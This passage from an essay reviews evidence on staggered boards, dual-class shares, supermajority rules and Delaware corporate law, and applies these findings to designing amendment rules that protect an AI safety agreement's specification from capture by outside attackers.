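| Independent after 30 months | 47% | 23% |
| Average return to shareholders over 9 months | 31.8% | 43.4% |

No bidder in the sample gained control of an effective staggered board by winning elections, and the researchers knew of no earlier case. Bidders won the first election in five recent contests, inside and outside the sample, but only one of those bidders, the timber company Weyerhaeuser, went on to buy its target.

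Shareholders lost because fewer companies were sold. Over nine months they gained about 18% if the company stayed independent and about 55% if it was sold. Defenders of staggered boards say directors use their stronger position to bargain for a higher price. Premiums in completed deals were higher at companies with effective staggered boards, at 54.4% against 49.6%, but the gap could easily be chance in so small a sample. After adjusting for other differences between the bids, the researchers estimated that effective staggered boards reduced shareholders' returns by 8 to 10 percentage points.

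Mark Gordon, in *Takeover defenses work. is that such a bad thing?*, replied that nobody should be shocked that takeover defenses work. He argued that staggered boards keep a company's bargaining power from depending on how soon its next annual meeting falls. The study he was answering also addresses only part of the dispute about staggered boards, because it covers companies that had already received a hostile bid and cannot show whether they had been better or worse run in the years before the bid.

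### The dispute over company value

Studies of company value try to measure all of those effects together. In *The Costs of Entrenched Boards*, Bebchuk and Cohen (2005) found that companies with staggered boards had a lower Tobin's Q. The association was stronger when the staggered board was in the charter than in the bylaws, which shareholders could amend to repeal it. Later researchers put the difference at roughly 17%, which is surprisingly large. Thomas Bates, David Becher and Michael Lemmon estimated that removing staggered boards' deterrent effect on takeovers would raise company value by only 1.1%.

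Part of the gap may arise because struggling companies are more likely to protect themselves, as with pills. Bebchuk and Cohen tried to rule this out by using each company's board structure in 1990. They reasoned that shareholders later in the decade were rarely willing to approve new staggered boards and could not remove old ones. But a company that was weak in 1990 may have stayed weak.

Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe instead compared each company with itself before and after a change in its board. Across 3,076 companies from 1978 to 2015, they found that, contrary to the earlier studies, value rose after companies adopted staggered boards and fell after they abolished them. *The Shareholder Value of Empowered Boards* (Cremers and Sepe, 2016) argues that the earlier studies had cause and effect the wrong way round, and that low value led companies to seek protection. Their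 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, favors the explanation that a staggered board makes a company's promises more credible. A large customer or a partner in a joint project will invest more in the relationship if a takeover is unlikely to end it. The gains were larger in companies with such relationships and in companies that invested heavily in innovation.

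Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon (2018), in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, tested both approaches on up to 2,961 companies from 1990 to 2013. With Bebchuk and Cohen's variables, companies with staggered boards were about 2% less valuable. The difference shrank and lost statistical significance when they controlled for other characteristics, such as sales growth and profit margin, and practically vanished when they also controlled for each company's other defenses. Faster-growing and more profitable companies were less likely to have staggered boards, so the earlier method had attributed the effects of poor performance to the boards.

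They then compared each company with itself over time, as Cremers, Litov and Sepe had, and again found a positive effect of about 2.5% to 4% over the whole period. This method controls only for traits that don't change, and few companies stay the same for more than twenty years. When they split the period in two, the effect was negative in the first half and positive in the second, and no longer significant in either.

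This is weaker evidence for "no effect" than it may seem, because splitting the data leaves fewer changes to learn from, and the full sample contained only 61 adoptions and 297 removals. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −8% to +3% for 1991 to 2002, and −1% to +5% for 2003 to 2013. Amihud and colleagues conclude that staggered boards help some companies and harm others.

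The Airgas rulings gave researchers another way to separate cause from effect. The October 2010 decision weakened many staggered boards in Delaware, and the November reversal restored them. Alma Cohen and Charles Wang found that share prices moved as if investors thought staggered boards were harmful. Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov adjusted the data and the method and found no significant effect. Share prices over a few days cannot show how managers would behave over several years.

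### The Massachusetts law

The best long-run evidence on staggered boards comes from a law that one company's managers obtained to fight a takeover. In March 1990 the British company BTR bid $75 a share for Norton, a Massachusetts maker of abrasives, and began a proxy contest to replace its directors. Norton's managers, helped by the law firm that had invented the poison pill, persuaded the state legislature to impose staggered boards on every company incorporated in Massachusetts. The governor signed the law on April 18, about a month after the bid, and called it a victory in a second War of Independence. Less than two weeks later Norton agreed to sell itself to a French company at a higher price. Incumbents who are about to lose under the rules of a safety agreement may likewise look for a higher authority that can change them.

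The law was a natural experiment for the other companies. *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (Daines, Li and Wang, 2021) compared 57 companies that the law affected with 114 similar companies elsewhere, using data from 1984 to 1997. Tobin's Q rose by an average of 14.3% more at the affected companies over the seven years after the law. They also invested more, obtained more patents and became more profitable. Nearly all the gains came from companies that were young or spent heavily on research, and especially from those that Wall Street analysts followed closely. The researchers infer that protection let managers make investments whose value outsiders could not yet see.

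The typical company in this study was small and young, and about half were in information technology. The researchers report that the technology boom of the 1990s does not explain their results. But L. Mick Swartz, who studied share prices when legislators introduced and passed the law, found no significant reaction among companies that did not already have staggered boards, so investors apparently did not expect the law to raise those companies' value by a seventh.

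Daines and colleagues also looked at large listed companies across the country between 1990 and 2007. Staggered boards were associated with higher value at young companies that were hard for outsiders to assess, and with lower value at mature ones. This nationwide result is only a correlation, but it would explain much of the disagreement between studies, because databases of large companies mostly cover businesses that have outgrown the benefit, while the Massachusetts sample includes many that had not.

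Companies' behavior is broadly consistent with this. *Classified Boards* (Guernsey, Guo and colleagues, 2022) examined over 12,500 companies and found that between 1996 and 2020 the share with staggered boards fell from 58% to 30% in the S&P 1500, an index of larger companies, but rose from 40% to 53% among all other companies. The published version, *Thirty Years of Change* (2025), covers nearly all American public companies from 1991 to 2020. It found that companies rarely gave up staggered boards in the 1990s but became more likely to do so as they matured in later decades. Investor pressure also played a part. A project at Harvard Law School asked 129 companies in the S&P 500 to abolish their staggered boards, and 121 did.

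### Overlapping terms for an amending body

The parties to a safety agreement could copy the staggered board by giving members of the amending body overlapping terms. If three of nine members left each year, a party that started with no allies would need one to two years to fill five seats. If it already had two sympathetic members whose terms had longer to run, it could reach five by filling one year's vacancies. If amendments required seven votes, a party with no allies would need two to three years.

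As with a corporate staggered board, the founding agreement would have to fix the number of seats and limit removal to misconduct, and the amending body should not be able to change either rule by an ordinary vote. The Airgas case also shows that the agreement should define terms by exact dates. A supreme court had to decide that "the third year" meant about three years, and software enforcing the same phrase would probably have allowed the January meeting.

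Overlapping terms protect against someone who wins appointments, but not against someone who bribes or threatens the members already in office. The parties could guard against that by requiring two approvals with a change of membership in between. Sweden's parliament, for example, has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election between the votes. On a body of nine that replaces three members a year, one change of membership would not be enough, because an attacker could bribe or threaten five of the six members who would still be there for the second vote. After two annual changes, only three of the original members would remain, so the attacker would also need at least two newcomers for a majority.

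The delay gives other parties time to work out what a proposed amendment would permit and to choose new members accordingly. New members may also change their views after seeing the evidence, as Air Products' nominees did, although an entrenched majority could use the same time to win them over to a bad cause. But delay is only useful if somebody is watching and can act. It slows reformers as much as looters, and in corporate contests it has often helped incumbents because the bidder gave up or ran into trouble of its own.

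The two designs differ in how quickly they can correct a faulty specification. With overlapping terms, members who recognize the fault can correct it at once, and the delay matters only if they refuse. With two approvals, even a unanimous body has to wait. Suppose a fault creates a 2% chance of a serious accident each month. The total risk is 2% if the correction takes one month, but about 30% if it takes 18 months, the average wait for two annual changes of membership. The parties could reduce this risk by letting a simple majority suspend the affected AI systems until the fault is corrected, though they would lose the use of those systems in the meantime.

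The evidence that staggered boards help young companies most is a poor guide to when a specification needs protection. Young companies benefit because outsiders cannot yet judge their plans, whereas a young specification probably contains more mistakes than it will later, and its drafters will want to correct them quickly. It may be better to begin with overlapping terms alone and add the second approval once corrections are rare.

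## Dual-class shares: giving founders more votes than their stake

Dual-class shares let founders choose a company's directors by keeping most of the votes without owning most of the stock. Poison pills and staggered boards, by comparison, protect directors whom shareholders can eventually replace. A dual-class company issues two or more classes of shares with the same claim on profits but different voting power. It sells the low-vote class to the public and leaves the high-vote class with the founders. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX did this in June 2026, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. Its public shares carry one vote each, and the insiders' shares carry ten. Musk owns about 42% of the equity and controls more than 80% of the votes (Adams and Ferreira, 2026, *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*).

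American companies first issued nonvoting common stock in 1898. By 1926 the New York Stock Exchange was refusing to list it, but companies returned to unequal voting rights during the takeover wave of the 1980s. Since 1994 the exchanges have let companies go public with several classes of stock but barred listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' votes. Founders who want extra votes therefore generally have to arrange them before the company goes public, whereas a board can adopt a poison pill overnight.

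More companies now go public with dual-class shares. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 37 dual-class companies among the 90 American IPOs of 2025, or 41%, compared with about 10% since 1980. Adams and Ferreira leave out a partnership structure that companies mostly choose for tax reasons, and get about 35% for 2025. One explanation, which they cite from the legal scholars Libson and Hannes, is that institutional investors have pressed older companies to give up poison pills and staggered boards, so founders prefer a defense that investors cannot later take away.

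### The arithmetic of control

Suppose the founders own a fraction *a* of the shares, each of their shares carries *k* votes, and every other share carries one. In a company with N shares, the founders have kaN votes and everyone else has (1 − a)N. The founders' fraction of the votes is therefore:

v = ka / (ka + 1 − a)

Founders who own a fraction *a* of the equity, in shares with *k* votes each, have a majority over holders of one-vote shares when *ka* is greater than 1 − *a*, or when *a* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes a share, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1% of the equity. With 20 votes it is 4.8%, and if the public's shares have no votes, any stake is enough. Musk's 42% stake, at ten votes a share, would carry 88% of the votes if no one else held ten-vote shares, but some other insiders do.

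The next table shows what happens as founders with ten-vote shares sell, assuming that each share they sell becomes an ordinary one-vote share.

| Founders' equity | Founders' votes | Gap (percentage points) | Votes divided by equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.9% | 40.9 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 87.0% | 47.0 | 2.2 |
| 24% | 75.9% | 51.9 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 52.6% | 42.6 | 5.3 |
| 9% | 49.7% | 40.7 | 5.5 |

If founders' shares carry ten votes each and other shares carry one, founders who start with half the company can sell four fifths of their stake and still win every vote that needs a simple majority. As they sell, the difference between their share of the votes and their share of the equity grows until their equity share, *a*, falls to 1/(√k + 1), where *k* is the number of votes per founder share. That is about 24% for k = 10. The difference then shrinks, but the ratio of votes to equity keeps rising.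 Researchers have used both measures, so two studies of "the gap" may measure somewhat different things.

If the founders own 10% of the company, an outsider could buy every other share and still have only 47% of the votes. A poison pill makes such a purchase ruinously expensive, whereas dual-class shares keep it from giving the buyer control unless the founders agree.

### Getting rid of the extra votes

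Abolishing the extra votes damages the rights of the high-vote class, so it needs that class's separate approval. Founders who own most of the class can therefore block the change even after they have lost their majority of the total vote. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) traces the histories of about 1,150 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2022 and notes that a switch to equal votes typically has the approval of shareholders across both classes.

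The class vote protects the public less well, because an amendment that changes the company's purpose treats both classes alike and so would not normally trigger a separate vote. Founders with a majority of the votes can pass it together with the board they elected. Their extra votes protect the company's mission from outsiders only while the founders still believe in it.

A sunset clause can end the extra votes without the founders' consent, if the charter includes one from the start. There are three main kinds:

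- **By date.** The classes merge after a fixed period, commonly seven to ten years. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large American investors, has asked the exchanges to require a limit of seven years.
- **By event.** The extra votes end when a founder dies, becomes incapacitated, leaves the company or transfers the shares. Anthropic's founders, for example, would lose a share with 50.1% of the votes once fewer than three of the seven had remained in the entity that holds it for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.
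- **By shrinking stake.** The extra votes end when the founders' equity falls below a set level. The level matters a great deal. With ten votes a share, a floor of 5% comes into play only after the founders have already lost their majority, while a floor of 20% would end their control when they still had 71% of the votes.

Winden (2018) also lists sunsets tied to performance and to fiduciary duty. Sunsets are common but often weak. In earlier work that Adams and Ferreira describe, Kim and Michaely found that two thirds of dual-class companies had a sunset, but most depended on transfers or ownership levels, which the controlling shareholder decides. Only 15% of the dual-class companies that went public between 1994 and 2015 had merged their share classes by the end of the sample.

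### Do extra votes hurt the other shareholders?

A founder with 10% of the equity bears only ten cents of every dollar the company wastes. If the founder also holds a majority of the votes, the shareholders who bear the other ninety cents can't outvote them. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) tried to separate the effect of insiders' equity stakes from the effect of their voting power. In its data from 1995 to 2002, insiders at dual-class companies held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the rights to cash flow. Company value rose with insiders' cash-flow rights and fell with their votes.

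The second half of that result, the harm from votes, is less certain. To separate cause from effect, Gompers and colleagues also predicted each company's structure from traits it had when it went public, such as whether it was named after a person. With this correction, the harm from votes almost entirely lost statistical significance, while the benefit of a larger financial stake mostly remained. Adams and Ferreira doubt the correction because a company named after someone is more likely to have a founder or family in charge, which may affect its value directly.

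*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) examined how managers used their freedom, with samples of up to 503 dual-class companies from 1995 to 2003. Where insiders had more votes relative to their cash-flow rights, a dollar of company cash was worth less to outside shareholders, and chief executives earned more. Managers at these companies also made more acquisitions that reduced shareholder value, and their large capital projects added less to it.

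This is what one would expect if managers were using their control for private benefit. But Masulis and colleagues measured the ratio of votes to cash-flow rights, which can more than double while founders' votes fall, as the table above shows. Founders' small financial stakes might therefore explain the results, even if their votes do no harm. They also did not correct for the possibility that companies prone to these problems choose dual-class shares. Together, the two studies make a better case for keeping founders' money at risk than for equal votes.

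### Long projects and a fading premium

The case for founder control is that outsiders may not recognize a project's value early on. In a model by Thomas Chemmanur and Yawen Jiao, a founder chooses between a project that quickly shows its quality and a more valuable one that looks disappointing at first. If shareholders can replace the founder, poor early results may lead to a fight for control, so the founder picks the quick project. Extra votes protect the founder from being replaced, but they also let an untalented founder make little effort. Legal scholars make a similar argument about a founder's "idiosyncratic vision", which investors may be unable to price until it has succeeded or failed.

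Kim and colleagues add a second argument, about effort. A founder puts years of work into a company, and that work would be worth much less anywhere else. Once it is done, shareholders may prefer a new manager, and a founder who expects this will put in less effort. Secure control solves this problem but also lets the founder divert money. In their model, the diverted fraction of cash flow after *t* years is φ(1 − e^(−τt)), which starts at zero and rises toward a ceiling, φ. With a ceiling of 20% and τ = 0.1, it is about 8% after five years and 17% after twenty. For some parameter values, the benefit of the extra effort outweighs the diversion while the company is young, but the diversion later outweighs the benefit.

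The evidence on company value fits this pattern fairly well. *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) compares 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. At the end of the IPO year, the dual-class companies had an average Tobin's Q of 3.20, against 2.81 for the single-class companies. After further adjustments, the dual-class companies had a premium through the sixth year and a discount of about 0.2 from the seventh. Only dual-class companies run by founders under 49 had a premium at the IPO.

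Over the first eight years, insiders' average equity fell from 44% to 34%, while the gap between their votes and their equity widened from 15 to 23 percentage points. These averages imply that insiders sold ten points of equity but gave up only about two points of votes. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap had widened. But the study is descriptive, and companies in high demand at their IPO may get both a high price and the voting terms their founders want.

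Kim and colleagues instead followed companies that changed their structure after listing. At 186 companies that switched to dual-class shares, Tobin's Q rose by 0.21 in the year of the switch, relative to companies that kept a single class. The gain had essentially disappeared after ten years, but citations to the companies' patents stayed higher. Roughly the reverse happened at the 224 companies that merged their share classes. Companies chose when to switch, which weakens any causal claim, although the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

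When Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934, investors welcomed the ban at companies that had adopted the structure after incorporating, but reacted slightly negatively at companies that had had it from the start.

Ritter's data cover many more companies but measure shareholders' returns in the first three years after an IPO. The last column compares each company with others of similar size and similar book value relative to market value.

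| IPOs from 1980 to 2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Relative to the market | Relative to similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

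Dual-class technology companies did strikingly well, but when Ritter compared similar companies in other industries, the class structure made little difference. The extra votes may not have caused the gains, because founders with the most promising companies have the most bargaining power and can insist on control where others cannot. Three years is also too short to reach the period in which Cremers and colleagues find a discount.

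### The case against perpetual control

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that founders have perverse incentives to keep their extra votes even after the benefits fade. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company that would be worth $1 billion more with equal votes. The founder would gain $100 million from the change, but will refuse it if control is worth more than that in pay, perks or influence. The smaller the stake, the less the founder gains by agreeing. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, a later paper by Bebchuk and Kastiel, examines ways to make controllers keep a minimum fraction of the equity.

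In February 2018 Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, called for curbs on perpetual dual-class shares. According to a critical post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2018), he warned of "corporate royalty", managers who would inherit control through family ties. His staff had compared 157 dual-class IPOs from the previous 15 years, of which 71 had sunset clauses and 86 did not. The companies without sunset clauses traded at a significant discount seven or more years after listing, according to IAS Plus' *SEC commissioner calls for curb on dual-class 'forever' shares* (2018).

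The analysis was preliminary, and the timing of the divergence makes its cause uncertain. *The Problem of Sunsets* (Fisch and Solomon 2019) reports that the two groups began to diverge two years after the IPO, long before a seven-year or ten-year limit would have taken effect. Investors may have been anticipating the expiry, or the founders who accepted sunsets may have been running different kinds of companies from the beginning.

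Fisch and Solomon take no position on whether dual-class shares are good for companies, but object to compulsory time limits on them. A date chosen at the IPO cannot reflect how the company will develop. Seven to ten years is too long to wait if the founder's vision turns out to be wrong, and may be too short if it is right. They also warn that a fixed date gives holders of high-vote shares bad incentives. A founder with one year of control left might, for instance, rush to sell the company.

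Some investors would solve this by letting shareholders vote to extend the founder's control. Fisch and Solomon doubt that institutional investors, who would dominate such a vote, have the right incentives to extend control even when it is valuable. They prefer sunsets that take effect when the founder leaves, the shares are transferred or the founder's stake becomes much smaller, and would let companies and investors negotiate them.

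Kim and colleagues also object that a founder who expects to lose control will invest less in the company from the start. When companies merged their share classes, value fell at first at those without sunsets, but there was no discernible effect at those with them. They infer that founders with sunsets were already putting in less effort and so had less to withdraw, and conclude that the case for sunsets is not clear-cut. But investors in a company with a sunset already expect the classes to merge, so its share price may have largely reflected the change beforehand.

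Extra votes also protect chief executives less than critics of dual-class shares assume. Aran, Broughman and Pollman compared 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with similar single-class ones, as Adams and Ferreira report. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after the IPO at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others. Takeovers accounted for the whole difference, since buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies but only 16% of the dual-class ones. Apart from takeovers, about 7% of chief executives left each year in both groups. The sample is small, but Adams and Ferreira likewise found no evidence of longer tenure among 466 dual-class companies. So dual-class shares seem to deter takeovers without making chief executives unusually hard to replace. However, the controlling shareholder is often someone else, who stays in place when the chief executive is replaced.

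### Extra votes for a specification's drafters

Dual-class shares stop a buyer from taking control by buying the public's shares, but they can make it easier to take control by buying the founders' shares. If founders control a company with 10% of its stock, a buyer needs only that 10%, provided the shares keep their extra votes when sold. In a theory that Ferreira helped develop, this is an advantage because control can pass to a better manager in a smaller and easier deal. For a safety rule it is also a danger, because control can pass just as easily to someone worse.

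An AI safety agreement could similarly give the parties that drafted its specification extra votes on amendments. The drafters know why they wrote each clause and which accident it should prevent, but later members may not. Suppose the agreement has 12 parties, three of them drafters, and a simple majority of votes can amend the specification. If each drafter had four votes and every other party had one, the drafters would hold 12 of the 21 votes. Alternatively, the agreement could keep equal votes but also require the consent of two of the three drafters, much as a high-vote class can veto changes to its own rights.

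To compare these rules, suppose an attacker has an independent 20% chance of winning over each party by bribing it, threatening it or replacing its representative.

| Rule | Chance that the attacker can rewrite the specification | Chance that the attacker can block every correction |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Four votes for each drafter | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| One vote each, with a drafters' veto | 0.3% | 11% |

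The weighted votes make a hostile rewrite about eight times as likely, because an attacker can succeed by winning over just the three drafters instead of the seven parties needed with equal votes. The real risk could be higher, because drafters who share a government, an investor or a close working relationship might give way together. If all three always gave way together, the probability would rise from 3.3% to 20%. A veto avoids this danger but lets an attacker keep a flawed rule in place by winning over only two drafters.

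The drafters' veto helps most against an attacker who brings in new voters, which is the closest equivalent to an outsider buying shares. Suppose nine newcomers friendly to the attacker join the agreement. With equal votes, the attacker then needs only two of the original 12 parties for a majority of 21. With the veto, those two must both be drafters. If the founders expect membership to grow, that may justify a veto, but it would not justify giving the drafters enough votes to rewrite the specification by themselves.

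Either privilege should expire, most naturally when a specified event occurs. A company that drafted the agreement may be taken over, and a government may pass to people who reject what their predecessors signed. The agreement could end a drafter's privilege when control of that drafter changes, although a government might then lose its privilege at the next election. Giving the privilege to named individuals would avoid that problem, but individuals are easier to threaten than companies or governments.

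A stake-based sunset is harder to apply to AI safety rules. The corporate evidence suggests that control works better when the person who has it also shares in the losses from mistakes. A drafter that no longer runs any AI systems under the specification would lose little from a needlessly strict rule. But a developer with a lot of money at stake may have the strongest reasons to loosen the rule, so a drafter with no financial interest could protect it better.

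A fixed date would end the drafters' privilege in cases that no event clause foresees. The seven-year mark in the studies of company value doesn't show how long the privilege should last, because drafters' knowledge of AI could go out of date much sooner. An attacker could also wait for the date, and the other parties would gain power by refusing to renew the privilege, even if it was still useful. The agreement should therefore set the terms of renewal at the outset, as *Extending dual-class stock* proposes for company charters. It should also state that the specification stays in force when the privilege expires, because otherwise an attacker could get rid of the specification without winning any votes.

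## Supermajority rules, frozen charters and ways around them

A supermajority rule makes a company's rules harder to change, whoever owns the shares. It requires more than a simple majority, usually between 60% and 80% of the votes, to approve a merger, remove directors, or amend the charter or bylaws. In 2024, 56% of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, had such a rule for amendments, according to ISS-Corporate's *Are Supermajority Votes Headed for Extinction?* (2024). In the S&P 500, where investors have pressed companies to drop these rules, the figure was 35%, down from 43% in 2019. Supermajority rules count toward the entrenchment index, a common measure of how well a company's managers are protected.

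Perkins Coie suggests that a company consider reserving the supermajority threshold for the clauses that keep bidders out, such as those establishing a staggered board, and leaving its other rules easier to change. A company can also waive the threshold if a majority of the directors who were in office before a shareholder gained control approve the change. A rule with this waiver comes closer than most defenses to stopping looters without stopping reformers, but it relies on the earlier directors to tell them apart.

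### The arithmetic of turnout

Companies usually measure a supermajority against all outstanding shares, as they do for an ordinary vote on the charter. If the rule requires a fraction T of all shares and holders of a fraction p vote, supporters need T/p of the votes cast. If p is smaller than T, they cannot win.

| Turnout | Simple majority of all shares | Two thirds of all shares | 80% of all shares |
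|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 90% | 56% | 74% | 89% |
| 80% | 63% | 83% | 100% |
| 70% | 71% | 95% | impossible |
| 60% | 83% | impossible | impossible |

When the threshold is a share of all outstanding shares and turnout is 80%, a two-thirds rule requires five votes in favor for every vote against, and an 80% rule requires every vote cast. Low turnout makes an amendment easier to block. Under an 80% rule, opponents need just over 20% of the shares at full turnout, but just over 10% if 10% of the shares are absent.

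Low turnout has blocked governance changes at Tesla that nearly all voting shareholders supported. In 2019, two proposals to make the company's governance friendlier to shareholders each won over 99.5% of the votes cast, according to ISS-Corporate. They failed because they needed two thirds of all shares, and holders of only 52% took part. Tesla tried again in August 2022 to abolish its supermajority rules. More than 97% of those who voted were in favor, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022), but turnout was still below two thirds.

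### Who may amend the amendment rule

Suppose a charter requires 80% of all shares to abolish the staggered board, but only board approval and a simple majority of shares to repeal the 80% clause itself. The board and holders of 51% of the shares could repeal that clause first and then abolish the staggered board. A second clause could protect the first, but the second would need a third to protect it, and so on.

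Drafters protect a supermajority clause from repeal by making it cover itself. The drug company Eli Lilly requires the votes of 80% of all shares for several kinds of change, including any change to the 80% requirements. Delaware's corporation statute makes this protection automatic. If a charter requires a larger vote than the statute does, shareholders need that larger vote to repeal the requirement.

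A simple majority can normally adopt a clause that then takes an 80% vote to repeal. An attacker who briefly controlled a simple majority could therefore loosen an AI safety specification and then raise the threshold for changing it back. The founding agreement could prevent this by requiring an 80% vote to adopt an 80% threshold, and likewise for any other threshold.

A delay can sometimes serve the same purpose as a high voting threshold. Section 203 of Delaware's corporation law generally bars an investor who reaches 15% of the votes from merging with the company for three years. Perkins Coie explains that holders of a simple majority of all shares can opt the company out of this law, but the opt-out takes effect only after 12 months and does not apply to anyone who had already passed 15%. A bidder therefore can't use it to exempt its own deal, but shareholders who are willing to wait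 can still change the rule. One of the law's exceptions allows the merger if the board and holders of two thirds of the shares not owned by the investor approve it.

### Charters that nobody can amend

Many American investors hold their shares through brokers and never tell the broker how to vote. These uninstructed shares average about 10% of a company's total. Brokers used to vote them on many charter amendments, generally as management recommended. In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange stopped this, reasoning that brokers have no economic interest in the company and could distort the result. The uninstructed shares no longer added to the votes in favor, but they still counted toward the total that companies use to calculate their thresholds.

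In *Frozen Charters*, Hirst studied the three years after the change. Boards proposed 63 amendments that failed even though at least 90% of the votes cast were in favor. Under the old rule, 54 of them would have passed, assuming shareholders otherwise voted the same way. Few companies propose amendments in any given year, so Hirst also compared companies' thresholds with their usual turnout. He estimated that the change left 13% to 15% of American companies unable to amend part of their charters.

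The oil refiner Phillips 66 was one of them. Its board proposed an amendment that won over 98% of the votes cast but failed because it needed 80% of all shares. At 98% support, it could pass only if nearly 82% of shares were voted, so no more than about 18% could go unvoted. Uninstructed shares alone made up 16%. Similar amendments failed at Duke Energy and Goodyear, among others. Hirst discloses that he helped run a Harvard project whose clients sought many of these amendments.

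Hirst found little benefit to offset this drawback. He estimated that at only 0.1% of companies, the change would prevent brokers from pushing through an amendment that most shareholders opposed. That estimate reflects the amendments boards were proposing at the time, and some boards might propose worse ones if they could count on 10% of the votes. Hirst's preferred remedies include having brokers vote uninstructed shares in the same proportions as other shareholders, which would avoid giving management an automatic block of votes. The exchange has not gone back to the old rule. *Mass Corporate Governance* (2026) describes discretionary voting by brokers as effectively banned on most matters.

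Eli Lilly's board asked shareholders to repeal the company's 80% rules every year from 2010 to 2012 and from 2018 to 2025, and the proposal failed all eleven times. The board proposed the repeal again for the annual meeting in May 2026, where approval required about 756 million of the company's 945 million shares. Lilly already uses Hirst's remedy on a small scale in its employees' retirement plan, where shares without instructions are generally voted in line with the other participants' votes.

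The broker rule cannot explain Lilly's first failure, which came two years before the rule. In 2010, nearly 85% of the shares voted were in favor of repeal, according to the Indiana business newspaper IBJ, but holders of nearly 15% of all shares did not vote, so support came to about 72% of all shares. If the absent holders had voted in the same proportions as the rest, the repeal would have passed.

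Opposition from a large shareholder may also have contributed to the later failures. In *Advisory Shareholder Votes for Certain Directors at ELI LILLY AND COMPANY*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI, the proponent says that the Lilly Endowment, a charitable foundation that owns Lilly stock, opposes annual elections for all directors and can block them. If that is right, better turnout might not be enough, because a rule meant to stop a large shareholder from imposing changes would have given the Endowment a veto over them.

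### Contracts that leave the charter untouched

A locked charter does not stop a board from giving away its powers by contract. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with Ken Moelis, its founder and controlling shareholder, that required the board to get his consent before taking various actions, as Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* (2026) explains. Anyone who read only the charter would have thought the directors could take those actions on their own.

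A pension fund that owned shares sued, and in February 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down several of the terms because Delaware law gives the board the power to manage a company. The court accepted that the same terms would have been valid in the charter, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026). Unlike a charter amendment, a contract needs no shareholder vote, only the signatures of the company and the shareholder who benefits.

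Delaware's legislature responded later that year with section 122(18) of the corporation law, which lets companies sign such contracts with shareholders without amending their charters. The terms must still be ones the charter could lawfully contain, and the contract must not break any other mandatory rule of Delaware law, according to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*.

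The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling on January 20, 2026, because the pension fund had sued too late. The court held that the terms were at most "voidable", meaning that they stood unless someone challenged them in time. The time limit had started running when the parties signed in 2014. A "void" term would have had no legal effect however long the shareholders waited. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the terms were valid. A side contract can therefore stay in force despite a good legal objection if nobody raises it soon enough. *Altering Rules*, an article on who may change corporate governance by contract, proposes giving shareholders who did not sign such an agreement a part in the decision.

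### Changing the law above the charter

State law ranks above the charter, so a legislature can change shareholders' protection at thousands of companies without amending any charters. Delaware did this in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21, which created safe harbors, procedures that protect controlling shareholders and directors from lawsuits over deals between the company and its controller. Most such deals now qualify if either a committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested minority shareholders approve them, whereas courts had generally required both approvals for the same protection.

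A shareholder of Clearway Energy argued that Delaware's SB 21 unconstitutionally reduced the Court of Chancery's powers and took away claims that shareholders already had. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to use the safe harbors for transactions with controlling shareholders.

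The legislature acted amid concern that companies would leave. Potter Anderson, which represented the state in the case, reports that the bill's supporters stressed Delaware's position as the leading state for incorporation and the fees it earns from that. After the Court of Chancery struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla in early 2024 (a ruling the state Supreme Court later reversed), several well-known companies moved their incorporation out of the state. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) counts a net loss of 11 large public companies for Delaware between the start of 2024 and mid-2025, compared with a net gain of four in the previous two years. The loss is small, but Delaware's share of new listings also fell, from over 80% to 75% in the first half of 2025.

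Texas and Nevada compete for these companies with laws that favor management. *ExxonMobil Left New Jersey for Texas* (Walter, 2026) describes a 2025 Texas law that lets companies require a minimum stake before a shareholder can sue, and Nevada's reputation for protecting directors and officers broadly from liability. Nearly half of the companies that left Delaware in 2026 chose Texas, up from one in six two years earlier. Dell's shareholders approved a move there, according to Law360's *Dell Shareholders Approve Legal Move To Texas*. ExxonMobil moved there from New Jersey on July 1, 2026, after 71.3% of the shareholder vote favored it. The two main firms that advise investors on voting had opposed ExxonMobil's move because it would make suing harder.

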